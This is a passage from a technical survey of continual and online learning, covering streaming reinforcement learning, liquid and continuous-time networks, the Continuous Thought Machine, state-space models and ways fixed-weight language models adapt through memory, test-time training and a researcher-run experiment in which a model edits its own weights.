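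They also tested the method outside simulation. A small walking robot, using a frozen feature extractor for its camera, learned to face a chosen direction over 11 hours in a busy laboratory. Another agent learned to play the video game Pong from the screen image on a 240 MHz microcontroller with 512 kilobytes of memory. It won about 45 per cent of its games in the first 50,000 of 500,000 steps and about 97 per cent in the last 50,000.

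Researchers disagree about how much is lost by discarding experience. *Streaming Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability with Real-Time Recurrent Learning* (2026) credits Stream-X with removing the old argument that streaming wastes data. In *Squeezing More from the Stream*, Nilaksh, Clavaud and colleagues (2026) call streaming agents "notoriously sample-inefficient" and also train them to predict their own future internal representations, so that they learn more from each observation. Their method outperformed earlier streaming methods in three groups of games and still ran on a few ordinary processor cores. *Intentional Updates for Streaming Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses stability by choosing each step size to produce an intended change in the network's output rather than in its weights.

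*Partial Observability* also gives streaming agents a memory, which they need when the current observation leaves out relevant information. It uses real-time recurrent learning and restricts the networks' connections to keep the amount of computation manageable. Some networks can therefore maintain an internal state and learn at every step on ordinary computers.

In *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning*, Vitchutripop, Quarles and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated four-legged robot offline, then let it learn from a stream while they disabled a leg, made the floor slippery or moved its goals. Streaming improved its success rate by up to 90 per cent over the fixed policy, and the best streaming versions also beat comparable batch methods. The results were weaker when a robot had to handle objects. Performance declined over time, and recovery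 was limited in harder tasks. The researchers did not test whether the robots could still perform their original tasks, so the robots may have forgotten some of what they had learned as they adapted.

### What to score

Forgetting experiments usually measure accuracy on every task at the end of training, while Continual ImageNet and the streaming experiments measure performance on the current task. A method can do well on one and badly on the other.

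Lanzillota, Samiei and colleagues (2026), in *To Retain or to Adapt?*, argue that a learner should be scored by its average error over its whole life, with each error measured on the next observation. They compare two learners. One trains on all past tasks at once, and the other resets at each new task and trains only on that task. Remembering gives the first learner a head start but can leave it permanently biased towards conditions that no longer hold.

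Suppose the best weight for the current task is 1, and the best compromise with all past tasks is 0.8. A learner that stays at the compromise has a squared error of 0.04 on every step. A learner that resets to 0 and covers a tenth of the remaining distance per step starts with an error of 1, but its total error never exceeds about 5.3. Staying at the compromise therefore gives a lower total error only if the task lasts fewer than about 132 steps. Lanzillota and colleagues call this threshold the critical task duration. If the past tasks were less relevant and the best compromise were 0.2, the threshold would fall to about six steps. A learner that started at 0.8 and then trained only on the current task would beat both, with a total error of about 0.2, provided it had not lost its plasticity.

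They propose that a learner should predict which past experience will matter and keep only that. A simple version, which trains on a window of recent tasks, beat both extremes when the tasks drifted in a controlled way.

This measure is a better default than accuracy on old tasks, because some old answers become wrong. A network that predicts prices, for example, shouldn't get credit for remembering last year's. Useful memory still raises the score when old conditions return, as they did for the ant on alternating floors. The measure works less well for rare emergencies, which have little effect on an average unless they are weighted more heavily. Lanzillota and colleagues limit their claim to real-time performance and accept that full retention is the right standard when memory matters for other reasons.

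### Whether deep learning has to be abandoned

Dohare and colleagues write that deep learning "does not work" when learning must continue, by which they mean that networks trained with the existing standard algorithms end up learning little better than shallow ones. They say the problem is not intrinsic to deep networks. The experiments are strong evidence against simply continuing ordinary training, but weak evidence for abandoning backpropagation, since continual backpropagation, SPIN and Stream-X all still use it.

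These remedies do not need spikes or special chips either. The Pong experiment ran on a conventional microcontroller, and the main streaming agents used plain layered networks whose neurons have no state that evolves over time. Neuromorphic hardware might do the same work with less energy, but these experiments did not measure that.

The experiments also do not show that intelligence requires online learning. On Continual ImageNet, resetting the whole network before each task gives nearly the same final accuracy as continual backpropagation. By the 5,000th task, the reset network needed about 125 passes through the data to reach its best accuracy, while continual backpropagation needed about ten, so the benefit there was mostly faster training. An agent that stores no experience would lose everything it knew in a full reset, so continued plasticity affects what such an agent can do.

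These experiments do not show that deep learning has solved the problem. None of them showed a large network learning from each observation once, for a long time, while keeping both its useful knowledge and its ability to learn. Continual backpropagation does not address forgetting. The main Stream-X experiments used fairly small networks and mostly unchanging tasks. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found loss of plasticity in language models but did not test a remedy.

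## Simulation experiments on networks with continuous-time dynamics

Researchers can test what neural dynamics add by training several networks in the same way and varying only how their states evolve. Nearly all the networks in such experiments learn offline by backpropagation and then run with fixed weights, so good results are evidence that dynamics help, but not that online learning does. The usual baseline is the LSTM, the conventional network with memory cells. Its state also changes at every step, so most of the experiments compare one kind of dynamics with another.

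### Liquid time-constant networks

A simple leaky neuron has a fixed time constant τ. Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2020), in *Liquid Time-constant Networks*, let the input change it. In their networks, known as LTCs, each neuron's state x follows

dx/dt = −(1/τ + f) x + f A

where A is a constant and f is the output of a small neural network that reads the current input and the other neurons' states. Collecting the terms that multiply x gives an effective time constant of

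τ / (1 + τf)

If τ = 1 second and A = 1, a strong input that makes f = 9 per second moves the neuron's state toward 0.9 with a time constant of 0.1 seconds. If the input then stops and f drops to zero, the state decays ten times more slowly, with a time constant of 1 second. The weights inside f stay fixed as the network runs, so "liquid" does not mean that the network is learning.

A computer has to solve the equation in steps, and Hasani and colleagues use

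x_new = (x + Δt f A) / (1 + Δt (1/τ + f))

With f = 9 and steps of half a second, x goes from 0 to 0.75 and then 0.875, approaching 0.9. The simplest method, which extends the current slope in a straight line, instead gives 4.5 and then −13.5. Hasani and colleagues warn that a poor choice of method greatly affects performance.

The formula also shows that these networks resemble ordinary recurrent ones. At each step, the neuron keeps one-sixth of its old state when f = 9 and two-thirds when f = 0. An LSTM similarly uses a learned "forget gate" to control how much of its old state it keeps.

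Hasani and colleagues compared five kinds of network on seven datasets. The LTC performed best on four of them. Compared with the LSTM, it had a lower squared error in predicting traffic (0.099 against 0.169) and recognised more gestures (69.6 per cent against 64.6 per cent). The LSTM did slightly better on the other three datasets, including handwritten digits presented as a sequence.

The CT-RNN, another continuous-time network, resembles an LTC but has fixed time constants. It did worse than the LTC on six of the seven datasets and worse than the LSTM on six, though some of the differences were tiny. A neural ODE, in which a network directly sets the state's rate of change, came last on five. Letting the input change the time constant seems to have helped, but continuous time alone did not.

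Hasani and colleagues say that LTCs are not the obvious choice for learning long-term dependencies, because their gradients shrink over time, and that they need more time and memory than neural ODEs. A later version, the closed-form continuous-time network (CfC), avoids solving the equation. It calculates

x(t) = σ(−ft) g + [1 − σ(−ft)] h

where f, g and h are the outputs of three small networks, σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and t is time. With f = 2 per second, the state is 27 per cent g and 73 per cent h after half a second, and almost entirely h after two seconds. A delayed observation therefore changes the result even if its content is the same. According to *Continuous-Time Machine Learning* (2026), CfCs match the accuracy of LTCs at much lower computational cost, and developers have since built "liquid-inspired" models, the LFM2 family, with up to 8.3 billion parameters.

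### Driving and drone navigation

The best-known tests of liquid networks use real vehicles. *Robust flight navigation out of distribution with liquid neural networks* (Chahine, Hasani and colleagues, 2023) summarises earlier work in which fewer than two dozen liquid neurons learned to steer a ground vehicle from camera images. These networks performed better than other deep networks in conditions similar to those they were trained in. The neuron count excludes the convolutional network that first turns the pixels into features, so the whole system was considerably larger.

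Chahine and colleagues then tested networks on drones. A human pilot flew a drone toward targets in a forest, and the networks learned offline to imitate the recorded flights. In each test, the drone started about 10 metres from a red camping chair. To succeed, it had to get within 2 metres and keep the chair in the centre of its view for 10 seconds. Each network flew 40 times in each of four places, and the table gives the percentage of successful flights.

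| Network | Training woods | Other woods | Lawn | Patio with decoy chairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CfC (liquid) | 85 | 95 | 90 | 67.5 |
| NCP (liquid) | 100 | 95 | 57.5 | 52.5 |
| LSTM | 82.5 | 92.5 | 62.5 | 27.5 |
| ODE-RNN | 62.5 | 82.5 | 17.5 | 25 |
| GRU-ODE | 50 | 17.5 | 32.5 | 17.5 |
| Temporal convolution | 7.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The neural circuit policy (NCP) is a sparse, four-layer network of LTC neurons with wiring inspired by a worm's nervous system. The CfC network is also sparse and has four layers. ODE-RNN and GRU-ODE combine standard recurrent networks with differential equations.

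The CfC network did much better than the LSTM in unfamiliar places. On the patio, it reached the chair in 27 of 40 flights, compared with 11 for the LSTM. When the drone started 20 metres away, twice the training distance, the CfC succeeded in nine of ten flights and the LSTM in none. When the drone had to visit three chairs in turn among decoys, the CfC completed 14 of 20 runs and the LSTM completed six.

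The LSTM did slightly better than the NCP on the lawn, although Chahine and colleagues call this level of robustness "exclusive to liquid networks". Continuous time can't be the whole explanation for the liquid networks' robustness, because the LSTM beat both non-liquid networks with differential equations in all four places. The tests also mostly changed what the camera saw rather than when its frames arrived. Chahine and colleagues credit the causal structure of the liquid equations, which they think also leads the convolutional layers to learn better features. Sparse wiring or the form of gating might also have helped, and the comparison does not separate these possibilities.

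The networks also differ in size. *Gaussian Splatting to Real World Flight Navigation Transfer with Liquid Networks* (2024), a later drone study, compared a liquid network of 34 neurons with an LSTM about 25 times as large. The liquid network had no advantage in capacity, and its small size is useful on a drone. But a large network can overfit a small set of demonstrations, so an LSTM of that size may not be the strongest baseline.

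### The Continuous Thought Machine

In 2025 the company Sakana AI introduced a network whose output depends on how its neurons' activities vary together. Darlow, Regan and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Thought Machines*, argue that time should be central to AI if it is to rival human brains. Despite its name, the Continuous Thought Machine (CTM) runs in discrete steps, called ticks. To classify an image, it works as follows:

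1. A convolutional network turns the image into a set of features, once.
2. At each tick, an attention mechanism selects some of these features, and a shared network mixes them with the neurons' current activities.
3. Each neuron passes its last 25 inputs through its own small network to get its next activity.
4. The model updates a measure of how selected pairs of neurons have been active together.
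5. It uses these measures to predict the answer and to choose where to attend next.

The measure in step 4, called synchronization, is

S_ij(t) = Σ_k e^(−r_ij(t−k)) z_i(k) z_j(k) / √(Σ_k e^(−r_ij(t−k)))

where z_i(k) is neuron i's activity at tick k, the sums run over all ticks up to t, and r_ij sets how fast old activity loses its influence. Suppose r_ij = 0 and one neuron's activity over four ticks is 1, −1, 1, −1. If a second neuron does the same, S is 2. If it does the opposite, S is −2, and if its activity is 1, 1, −1, −1, S is 0. The second neuron's average activity is zero in every case, so S carries information that the average does not.

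Darlow and colleagues compared the CTM with LSTMs that also ran for several ticks per input.

| Task | CTM | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| List up to 100 moves through a 39 × 39 maze | high accuracy, even on long paths | began to fail after about 20 moves |
| Running parity of 64 values shown at once | 100% in some runs with 75 or 100 ticks | 67% at best |
| Arithmetic on remembered digits, 1 tick per input | worse than the LSTM | better than the CTM |
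| Arithmetic on remembered digits, 10 ticks per input | over 96% on the hardest training setting | at most 21% |
| Two control tasks and one navigation task | similar to the LSTM | similar to the CTM |

The CTM's success does not come from having more parameters. In the maze test it had 32.0 million, against 42.3 million for the single-layer LSTM, and in most of the other comparisons the two models had matched parameter counts. The effect of tuning is harder to judge. Darlow and colleagues say that the LSTM struggled with mazes even after significant tuning. They tried one to three layers and two different tick counts, but kept the other settings constant, and a network that trains unstably may need different settings.

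The CTM does best where the LSTM has to run for many ticks and becomes unstable to train. This suggests that the CTM is easier to train through many steps, possibly because S adds up activity from every tick. Each tick therefore affects the final answer directly, and its gradient does not have to pass back through dozens of recurrent steps. An early version of the CTM that read its answer from the neurons' current activity was hard to stabilise, which fits this explanation. Comparing the CTM with an LSTM whose output also summed over ticks would better test whether synchronization itself matters. Darlow and colleagues do not claim that the CTM can do anything on the digit task that an LSTM cannot.

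The CTM classified 72.5 per cent of ImageNet images correctly. Its developers do not present this as competitive, and instead emphasise how the model seems to work, with its attention moving smoothly over an image as its certainty rises. In *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve*, Hannagan (2026) tested this interpretation on the released model, using 1,000 images. Giving each image the attention queries from a different image reduced accuracy only from 72.3 to 67.5 per cent, while freezing attention at the first query reduced it to 48.0 per cent. The movement of attention is therefore important, but most of it follows the same schedule for every image.

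Hannagan also recorded the neurons' states and fed them to the synchronization measure in random order, and the ImageNet model's final accuracy stayed at 72 per cent. This is expected when r_ij is zero, because the measure is then a sum that does not depend on the order of its terms. Darlow and colleagues had already found meaningful decay in only 3 of 8,196 pairs. The model's final prediction therefore doesn't use the order of the states, but it does need the dynamics to produce varied states. When Hannagan froze the neurons after the fourth tick and let the measure keep accumulating, accuracy fell from 73 to 28 per cent.

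Hannagan attributes the rise in certainty largely to growth in the size of the model's output. If a pair of neurons repeated the same activity at every tick, the sum in S would grow in proportion to t and the divisor in proportion to √t, so after 50 ticks S would be about seven times its value after one, without any new evidence. Some real improvement also occurs, since the predicted class at tick 4 still differed from the final one for 38 per cent of images.

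These results come from one model trained on image classification, where the order of the ticks may not matter. In the maze model, about 3 per cent of pairs had meaningful decay, so that model may rely more on order. Hannagan's findings weaken the claim that the CTM computes with precise timing on ImageNet, but they do not explain its success in mazes.

### Time constants and delays in spiking networks

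Experiments that change a single temporal feature are easier to interpret than comparisons between whole architectures. For example, on the cue-counting task of Bellec and colleagues, which is artificial and requires about a second of memory, networks without slowly adapting thresholds failed even when trained with backpropagation through time. This result gives no reason to expect the same gain from adaptive thresholds on data without long gaps.

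Transmission delays are another feature that can be varied separately. *Learning Delays in Spiking Neural Networks using Dilated Convolutions with Learnable Spacings* (2023) treats delays as parameters to learn alongside the weights. For example, a neuron with a 5 ms time constant might receive one spike each from neurons A and B, 10 ms apart, with each spike raising its voltage by 1. Without delays, the voltage peaks at about 1.14 in either order, because 14 per cent of the first spike's effect remains when the second arrives. If A's spikes are delayed by 10 ms, the two spikes arrive together when A fires first, and the voltage reaches 2. When B fires first, they arrive 20 ms apart and the voltage reaches only 1.02. With a threshold of 1.5, the neuron then responds only when A fires first.

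Changing the weights instead would help much less. Even with the best unequal weights, the peaks for the two orders would differ by only about 12 per cent, which a little noise could hide. A larger network could also detect the order by passing one signal through extra neurons, so a learned delay is useful but not necessary.

The example also suggests which datasets can show a gain. In speech, the order of sounds changes the meaning, so delays give the network relevant information. If a network receives a still picture as a constant input, a delay only postpones the input and leaves the steady response unchanged. An average gain over both kinds of data would be a poor measure of the value of timing.

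### Continuous time or ordinary recurrence

One comparison in the paper by Hasani and colleagues comes close to isolating the effect of continuous-time dynamics. It uses results from 2019, when Rubanova, Chen and Duvenaud tested several networks on recognising activities such as walking, sitting and lying from 6,554 recorded sequences. An ordinary recurrent network that also received the time between observations reached 79.7 per cent accuracy. A network whose state decayed exponentially between observations reached 80.0 per cent, and an ODE-RNN, whose state evolved by a learned differential equation, reached 82.9 per cent.

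The difference of about three points between the first and last of these is reasonable evidence that continuous dynamics helped, although the parameters and computation added by a learned equation may also have contributed. Hasani and colleagues reached 88.2 per cent with an LTC, but they took the other networks' scores from the earlier paper instead of retraining them. They designed their experiment to match the earlier one, but small differences in procedure could still account for part of the gap.

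Continuous-time networks should have their greatest advantage when observations arrive at irregular times, since elapsed time enters their equations directly. *Accuracy, Memory Efficiency and Generalization* (2025) lists this as one of their natural advantages. An ordinary recurrent network would treat gaps of one second and ten seconds the same way unless it also received the gap as an input, as in the activity test. Handling irregular timing is therefore not unique to differential equations.

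The evidence for closed-loop control, in which a network's actions change what it observes next, is mixed. Liquid networks did well on drones, but other networks with differential equations did badly. The CTM did no better than an LSTM in its control and navigation tasks, even though its developers hid the velocities so that the networks had to use memory. Its large gains came on mazes and parity problems, where the input never changes, and on the digit task with ten ticks per input. When each input lasted only one tick, the LSTM did better on the digit task. The ability to train through many rounds of computation may therefore have mattered more than any match between the network's timing and the world's.

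Few of these comparisons use equal amounts of computation for each network. On the small image dataset CIFAR-10, the CTM and LSTM had the same number of parameters, but the CTM took about 2.4 times as long per pass. *LiquidMPPI* (2026), which uses liquid networks to predict a drone's motion inside its controller, leaves tests with equal computation to future work.

### State-space models

State-space models show that deep learning and neural dynamics are not alternatives. A layer in such a model starts from the differential equation

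dx/dt = Ax + Bu

where x is the layer's state, u is its input, and A and B are matrices. If u stays constant for a time Δ, the exact solution at the end of that time is

x_new = Āx + B̄u, with Ā = e^(AΔ) and B̄ = A⁻¹(Ā − I)B

where I is the identity matrix and A has an inverse. The computer only has to apply this update once per input. For a leaky neuron with a 20 ms time constant, A is −1/20 and B is 1/20 per millisecond, so steps of 1 ms give Ā = 0.951 and B̄ = 0.049. With a steady drive of 20 mV, the voltage after 20 steps is 12.642 mV above rest, exactly as in the continuous equation. The cruder 1 ms steps used earlier gave 12.830 mV.

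This update is also convenient for offline training. Write b for B̄u. Applying one step and then another gives

Ā₂(Ā₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (Ā₂Ā₁)x + (Ā₂b₁ + b₂)

which has the same form as a single step. A computer can therefore combine neighbouring steps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on. For 1,024 steps, it needs ten rounds to reach the final state and roughly ten more to fill in the states between. An LTC or a CTM has to take the 1,024 steps in order, because each update depends nonlinearly on the previous state. Darlow and colleagues call this the CTM's main limitation.

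State-space models get their nonlinearity from the operations between layers. Some, including the Mamba models introduced in 2023, also let the input set the step size Δ. A larger Δ makes the layer's old state fade faster, so the input controls how quickly that happens, much as it does in a liquid neuron. Since Δ does not depend on the layer's own state, the computer can still combine the steps in parallel. Developers have trained language models of this kind with billions of parameters on conventional processors.

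These models therefore have neural dynamics in the sense used here, even though they learn offline and need no spikes or special chips. With Ā = 0.9 and B̄ = 0.1, the update matches that of the fixed-weight unit described earlier, so a state-space model can adapt to new conditions without changing its weights.

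## Tests of language models whose weights stay fixed

Language models are the hardest case for the claim that a network trained offline cannot be intelligent, because they already do a wide range of skilled work. Defenders of the claim have to argue either that this work does not require intelligence or that something in the models keeps learning while the models do it.

### What models of late 2026 can do

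*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 projects in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis, most of them from freelance platforms. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The agent receives the client's brief and files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's.

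In October 2025 the best agent passed 2.5 per cent of projects. Eight months later, The Decoder reported 16.1 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published in November, describes Fable 5.2, a later version with better coding, reasoning and vision. Anthropic also reports that the new model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and took 30 hours to formalize the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, that is, to write it in a form a computer can check. AI has also proved mathematical results that had been open for decades.

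An agent's score does not establish that its weights stayed fixed while it worked, but they probably did, because the normal practice is to train a model once, freeze it and deploy it (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026, *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*). If so, a system can do a great deal of skilled work without changing its weights on the job. This doesn't show that a fixed dataset is enough to produce such a system, because training may include reinforcement learning, which produces new data as the model learns.

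The rise from 2.5 to 16.1 per cent occurred as developers replaced one model with another, not through learning by a single agent. According to *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the Center for AI Safety also paired newer models with stronger scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps. The rise is evidence that repeated offline training works, but some of it came from the scaffolding rather than the weights.

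The index also leaves out the jobs where learning would matter most. Mazeika and colleagues excluded work that involves dealing with people and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. Each project is self-contained, so an agent that forgot everything between projects would do just as well.

ARC-AGI-3 is more relevant to learning because it tests how efficiently an agent learns to act in unfamiliar interactive environments. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Claude Opus 5 easily leads other models on it. This lead does not show how the model compares with a person, but it makes it hard to argue that current models cannot adapt to anything new.

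### How a fixed model adapts

Most language models use attention to carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. For each token, an attention layer computes and stores a key, which acts as a label, and a value, which holds content. When the layer processes a later token, it compares that token's query with every stored key and draws mainly on the values whose keys match. The weights that produce the keys, values and queries stay fixed, while the store grows with every token.

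Each entry's share of the layer's attention is proportional to e raised to its matching score. If the right entry scores 5 and nine others score 0, the right one gets 94 per cent of the attention. With 999 others scoring 0, it would get only 13 per cent, but raising its score to 12 would give it more than 99 per cent. A long input can therefore draw attention away from a useful fact, but a model can still find the fact if it has learned to score the right key far above the others.

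The store lasts only as long as the input does. Developers extend it with retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents and inserts relevant passages into the input. They can also let the model save searchable notes. Both methods change the model's input. A network with fixed weights can in principle carry out a learning algorithm in its state, so neither method has an obvious theoretical limit apart from storage.

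### Tasks that written memory solves

Tablan and colleagues' simulated bank tasks show in more detail what notes can do. The agent could search about 700 policy documents even without memory. In one memory condition it learned only whether it had succeeded, and in the other it also received the correct actions after each failure.

| Model | Memory | Average success over four rounds | Tasks solved at least once, of 97 |
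|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | none | 6.4% | 13 |
| Mistral Large | success or failure only | 10.3% | 16 |
| Mistral Large | with corrections | 17.0% | 32 |
| Mistral Large | notes written by Sonnet 5 | 28.9% | 51 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | none | 24.8% | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | with corrections | 39.7% | 62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | notes written by Mistral Large | 31.4% | 46 |

Memory helped most on recurring tasks when someone had supplied the answer. Of the 84 tasks that Mistral Large never solved without memory, it solved 22 with corrections, but only five when it learned only whether it had succeeded. A note about a failure can rule out one action, but the model still has to find the right one.

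Memory helped little on tasks the agent had not tried before. The agent tried all 97 tasks once before repeating any, so late in the first round its memory already held lessons from most of the other tasks. Yet in that round Sonnet 5 solved 26 tasks with memory and 22 without it. By the fourth round, it solved 48 with memory. Tablan and colleagues suspect that the benchmark explains the small first-round gain, since each task tends to depend on its own rule. If they are right, the experiment could not have shown much transfer between tasks, even from an agent that was good at applying lessons from one task to another.

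They reject the objection that the notes merely store answers. They point out, fairly, that each round is a fresh conversation with a simulated customer, so the agent has to recognise when a rule applies. They also argue that the notes must hold general knowledge, because one model can use another's notes. This argument is weaker, because the second model used the notes on the same tasks, where stored answers would also have helped.

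Mistral Large failed 65 of the 97 tasks in all four rounds, even though it received the correct actions after each failure. When it solved a task with the help of corrections, it solved the same task again in the next round only 65 per cent of the time. Even when a model's notes contain the correct steps, it may not reliably find the right note or carry out the steps.

### Prompts and weight updates compared

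Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, compared changes to text with changes to weights directly. They took one small model, Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode off, and gave it material in stages. Between stages, one of eight methods updated the system:

- GEPA rewrites a single prompt, and ACE edits a running playbook of advice. Neither changes the weights.
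- SFT trains all the weights on correct answers. SDFT does too, but also pulls the model toward the answers its previous version would have given.
- GRPO and SDPO train all the weights by reinforcement learning on answers that the model generates.
- Cartridges compresses documents into a trained block of keys and values. In-place TTT changes some weights while the model reads.

GRPO shows how training can do without a fixed set of answers. The model answers each question eight times, a checker gives each answer a reward r, and training makes each answer more or less likely according to

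(r − average r) / (standard deviation of r)

If two of the eight answers are correct, each correct answer gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from them. Harrington and colleagues call this method "online" because its training data come from the current model, but it still trains in batches between stages.

| What changed between stages | Methods that did well | Methods that did badly |
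|---|---|---|
| Subject: tool use, then finance, then biology | SDFT ended at or above its starting accuracy on all three | GEPA gained almost 40% on finance, then lost nearly all of it during biology |
| Facts in Wikipedia, over three updates | GEPA scored highest on changed facts, and GRPO gained slightly without harming others | SDFT's score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 |
| Year of company filings, used to predict share prices | SDFT reached about 62% on later years | GEPA, ACE and GRPO got worse on later years |

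Harrington and colleagues conclude that prompts alone are not enough in most of these settings and that some kinds of change require learning in the weights. The results on the three subjects are the best evidence for this, but they are weaker than they look. GEPA carries only one prompt forward, so new instructions displace old ones. Nobody tested a searchable store with separate notes for each subject, which could have added new notes without overwriting old ones. The scoring also gave zero to a correct answer in the wrong format, so losing one line about formatting would lower the score in the same way as forgetting finance.

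The Wikipedia result largely disappeared when the researchers removed trivial edits and gave partial credit. In the revised test, SDFT neither learned the changed facts nor got worse on the unchanged ones, while GRPO and SDPO scored about 0.22 on the last update, versus 0.17 for the untrained model. Each test had only 50 questions on changed facts, so GRPO's average gain of 1.6 points in the original version is less than one question.

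The share-price result is fragile too. The 62 per cent can only refer to filings from 2020, the last year in the sequence. Each year had 50 held-out filings, so this means about 31 correct predictions, and tossing a coin would do at least as well about 6 per cent of the time. GRPO's failure is easier to explain, because a share price often moves for reasons unrelated to the filing, and GRPO then strengthens whatever reasoning happened to produce the lucky answer.

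A fourth experiment used chains of tasks in an e-mail program, where each step depended on the one before, such as creating a label, renaming it and then applying it to a message. An ACE playbook raised a 32-billion-parameter model's success on three-step chains from 32.4 to 46.5 per cent. The 8-billion-parameter model completed none at first, but reached 40 per cent after fine-tuning on more than a thousand successful runs by the larger model. Changing weights can therefore give a small model a skill it lacks. But this was ordinary offline training, so it does not show that the small model had to learn while doing the tasks.

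Every system did badly on long chains. DeepSeek-V3.2, without any added learning, completed 70 per cent of one-step tasks, 30 per cent of three-step chains, 23 per cent of five-step chains and none of the ten-step ones. Harrington and colleagues link such declines to models' failure to use the growing record of past actions well. But independent mistakes would produce almost the same pattern. An agent that succeeds at each step 70 per cent of the time would complete 34, 17 and 3 per cent of chains of three, five and ten steps, even with perfect memory. The decline is poor evidence that learning from context fails.

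### Weights that change while the model reads

Test-time training gives a model some weights that it updates as it reads. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) puts a small matrix W, called a fast weight, inside some of the model's layers. For a key k and a target value v, the loss is −⟨Wk, v⟩, which is low when Wk points strongly in the direction of v. One step of gradient descent gives

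W ← W + η v kᵀ

where η is the step size. Computing gradients for the whole model would take far more work.

Suppose W starts at zero, η is 1, and the model stores the value 3 under the key (1, 0). Reading with that key now returns 3. Reading with the similar key (0.6, 0.8) returns 1.8, although nobody stored anything there. If the value later changes to 5, the rule adds the new value to the old one and the model reads 8. Another family of models avoids this with the delta rule,

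W ← W + η (v − Wk) kᵀ

which replaces the 3 with 5. With a single number for each of W, k and v, this is exactly the update s + η(y − s·x)x that a fixed-weight network could carry out in its state. Developers have built that theoretical possibility into working language models. The 27-billion-parameter model that Fan and colleagues used has delta-rule memory of this kind in 48 of its 64 layers.

Whether fast weights count as weights or as state depends mostly on how long they last. By the definitions used here, a weight that changes with each input and then resets is state. In *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026), fast weights are memory for one sequence, and the slow weights that control how they change stay fixed during use. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) updates a matrix that ordinary models already have, so developers can add the ability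 without retraining from scratch. When Harrington and colleagues tested that method, they reset the fast weights after every input, so it is unsurprising that the method accumulated little from one stage to the next.

The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) uses persistence as the test for continual learning, meaning that what a model picks up in use has to affect its later behaviour. Some newer methods meet this test. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes methods that store a model's reasoning as small lasting memories, and others that add a "sleep" phase to move what the model learned in context into its long-term weights. According to *Continual Learning in Transition*, the division between training and use is giving way to a continuum of update speeds. If that continues, the argument about whether systems trained offline and then fixed can be intelligent will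 apply to fewer and fewer systems.

### Documents compiled into weights

A model could also turn a document into a lasting change in its weights, so that it no longer needs the text. The change is usually a low-rank adapter, which adds the product of two thin matrices, BA, to a large weight matrix W. A W with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns holds 16 million numbers, while a rank-8 adapter for it holds 64,000. Doc-to-LoRA trains a second network to read a document and produce such an adapter in one pass.

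*Doc-to-LoRA Analysis* (Derehag, 2026) tested whether these adapters could replace the text memory in MidBrain, a commercial memory system, using models with 2 and 4 billion parameters. On one set of questions about single passages, answers scored 0.882 for word overlap with the correct answer when the model had the text and 0.755 when it had the adapter. Among the questions that the model got right only with the text, 46 per cent of its wrong answers with the adapter were correct answers to another question about the same passage. The weights evidently held much of the content, but the model often retrieved the wrong part.

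As more documents were added, accuracy fell sharply with the adapters but stayed fairly stable with text in the input. A likely reason is that attention can give an irrelevant document almost no weight, whereas adapters are added together, as fast weights are, so each one affects every question. In one test on the smaller model, 16 adapters acted together in only the first eight layers and the relevant adapter acted alone after that, but the score was still only 0.111.

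Adapters did better when Derehag compiled all of a user's long-term notes as one document and left records of particular past conversations as text. The model then chose the correct option out of four 39.1 per cent of the time, compared with 39.0 per cent when everything was text, and the saving in tokens was modest. So putting information into weights does not in itself make it more useful, and context is clearly better at present for combining many separate documents.

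### A model that edited its own weights

The experiment by Fan and colleagues went further, because the model decided how to change its own weights. It used Qwen3.5, an open model with 27 billion parameters, and blocked all gradient calculations. In the later version of the experiment, each session ran as follows:

1. The model answered practice mathematics problems and received a report on how it had failed.
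2. It wrote code to inspect its weights and change some of them.
3. It compared the edited and unedited versions on the same practice problems, using at most 20 runs.
4. The software tested the final edit on 256 reserved problems, and the model then chose to submit or withdraw it.

The model withdrew in five of the first eight sessions. The three edits it submitted raised accuracy on 490 unseen problems by 0.5, 4.0 and 6.6 points, with the best edit raising it from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent. The smallest gain could easily be chance, but the other two are very unlikely to be.

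That edit reduced the share of answers that ran out of tokens from 33.6 to 26.1 per cent. The original model had often reached a correct answer and then repeated itself until it hit the token limit. The edit did not teach the model any mathematics, and the drop of 7.5 points is large enough to account for the whole gain in accuracy.

The edit added 0.5 to a setting called the time-step bias in all 48 delta-rule layers. In layers of this type, the step size is usually ln(1 + eˣ), where x includes this bias, so adding 0.5 increases the step by up to 65 per cent. A larger step makes old state fade faster, as in state-space models, and the model's stated reason for the edit was this faster fading. The largest improvement therefore came from adjusting the network's neural dynamics. The edit that gained 4.0 points changed one late layer in a different way, so faster fading is not the only remedy.

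Fan and colleagues emphasise that accuracy rose and never fell over the eight sessions. But every session started from the original weights, so no edit built on an earlier one. Three different results in random order would also rise steadily one time in six. The sessions lasted up to three hours and used batches of graded problems. This is a new way to change weights, but it is not online learning, and it is not yet an example of skills accumulating.

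The same model could also repair damage. Fan and colleagues made a copy of it and overwrote eight rows of one matrix with strong noise, after which the copy solved no problems. The undamaged model found the matrix, which held a value 1,397 times its median, and limited the extreme values there and in 19 other matrices. The copy then scored 33.0 per cent on mathematics, compared with 58.5 per cent for the original. On six sets of image problems that the repair session had not used, its score rose from 7.3 to 70.2 per cent, compared with 84.3 per cent for the original. The broad recovery makes sense because the repair removed a single fault that had affected everything.

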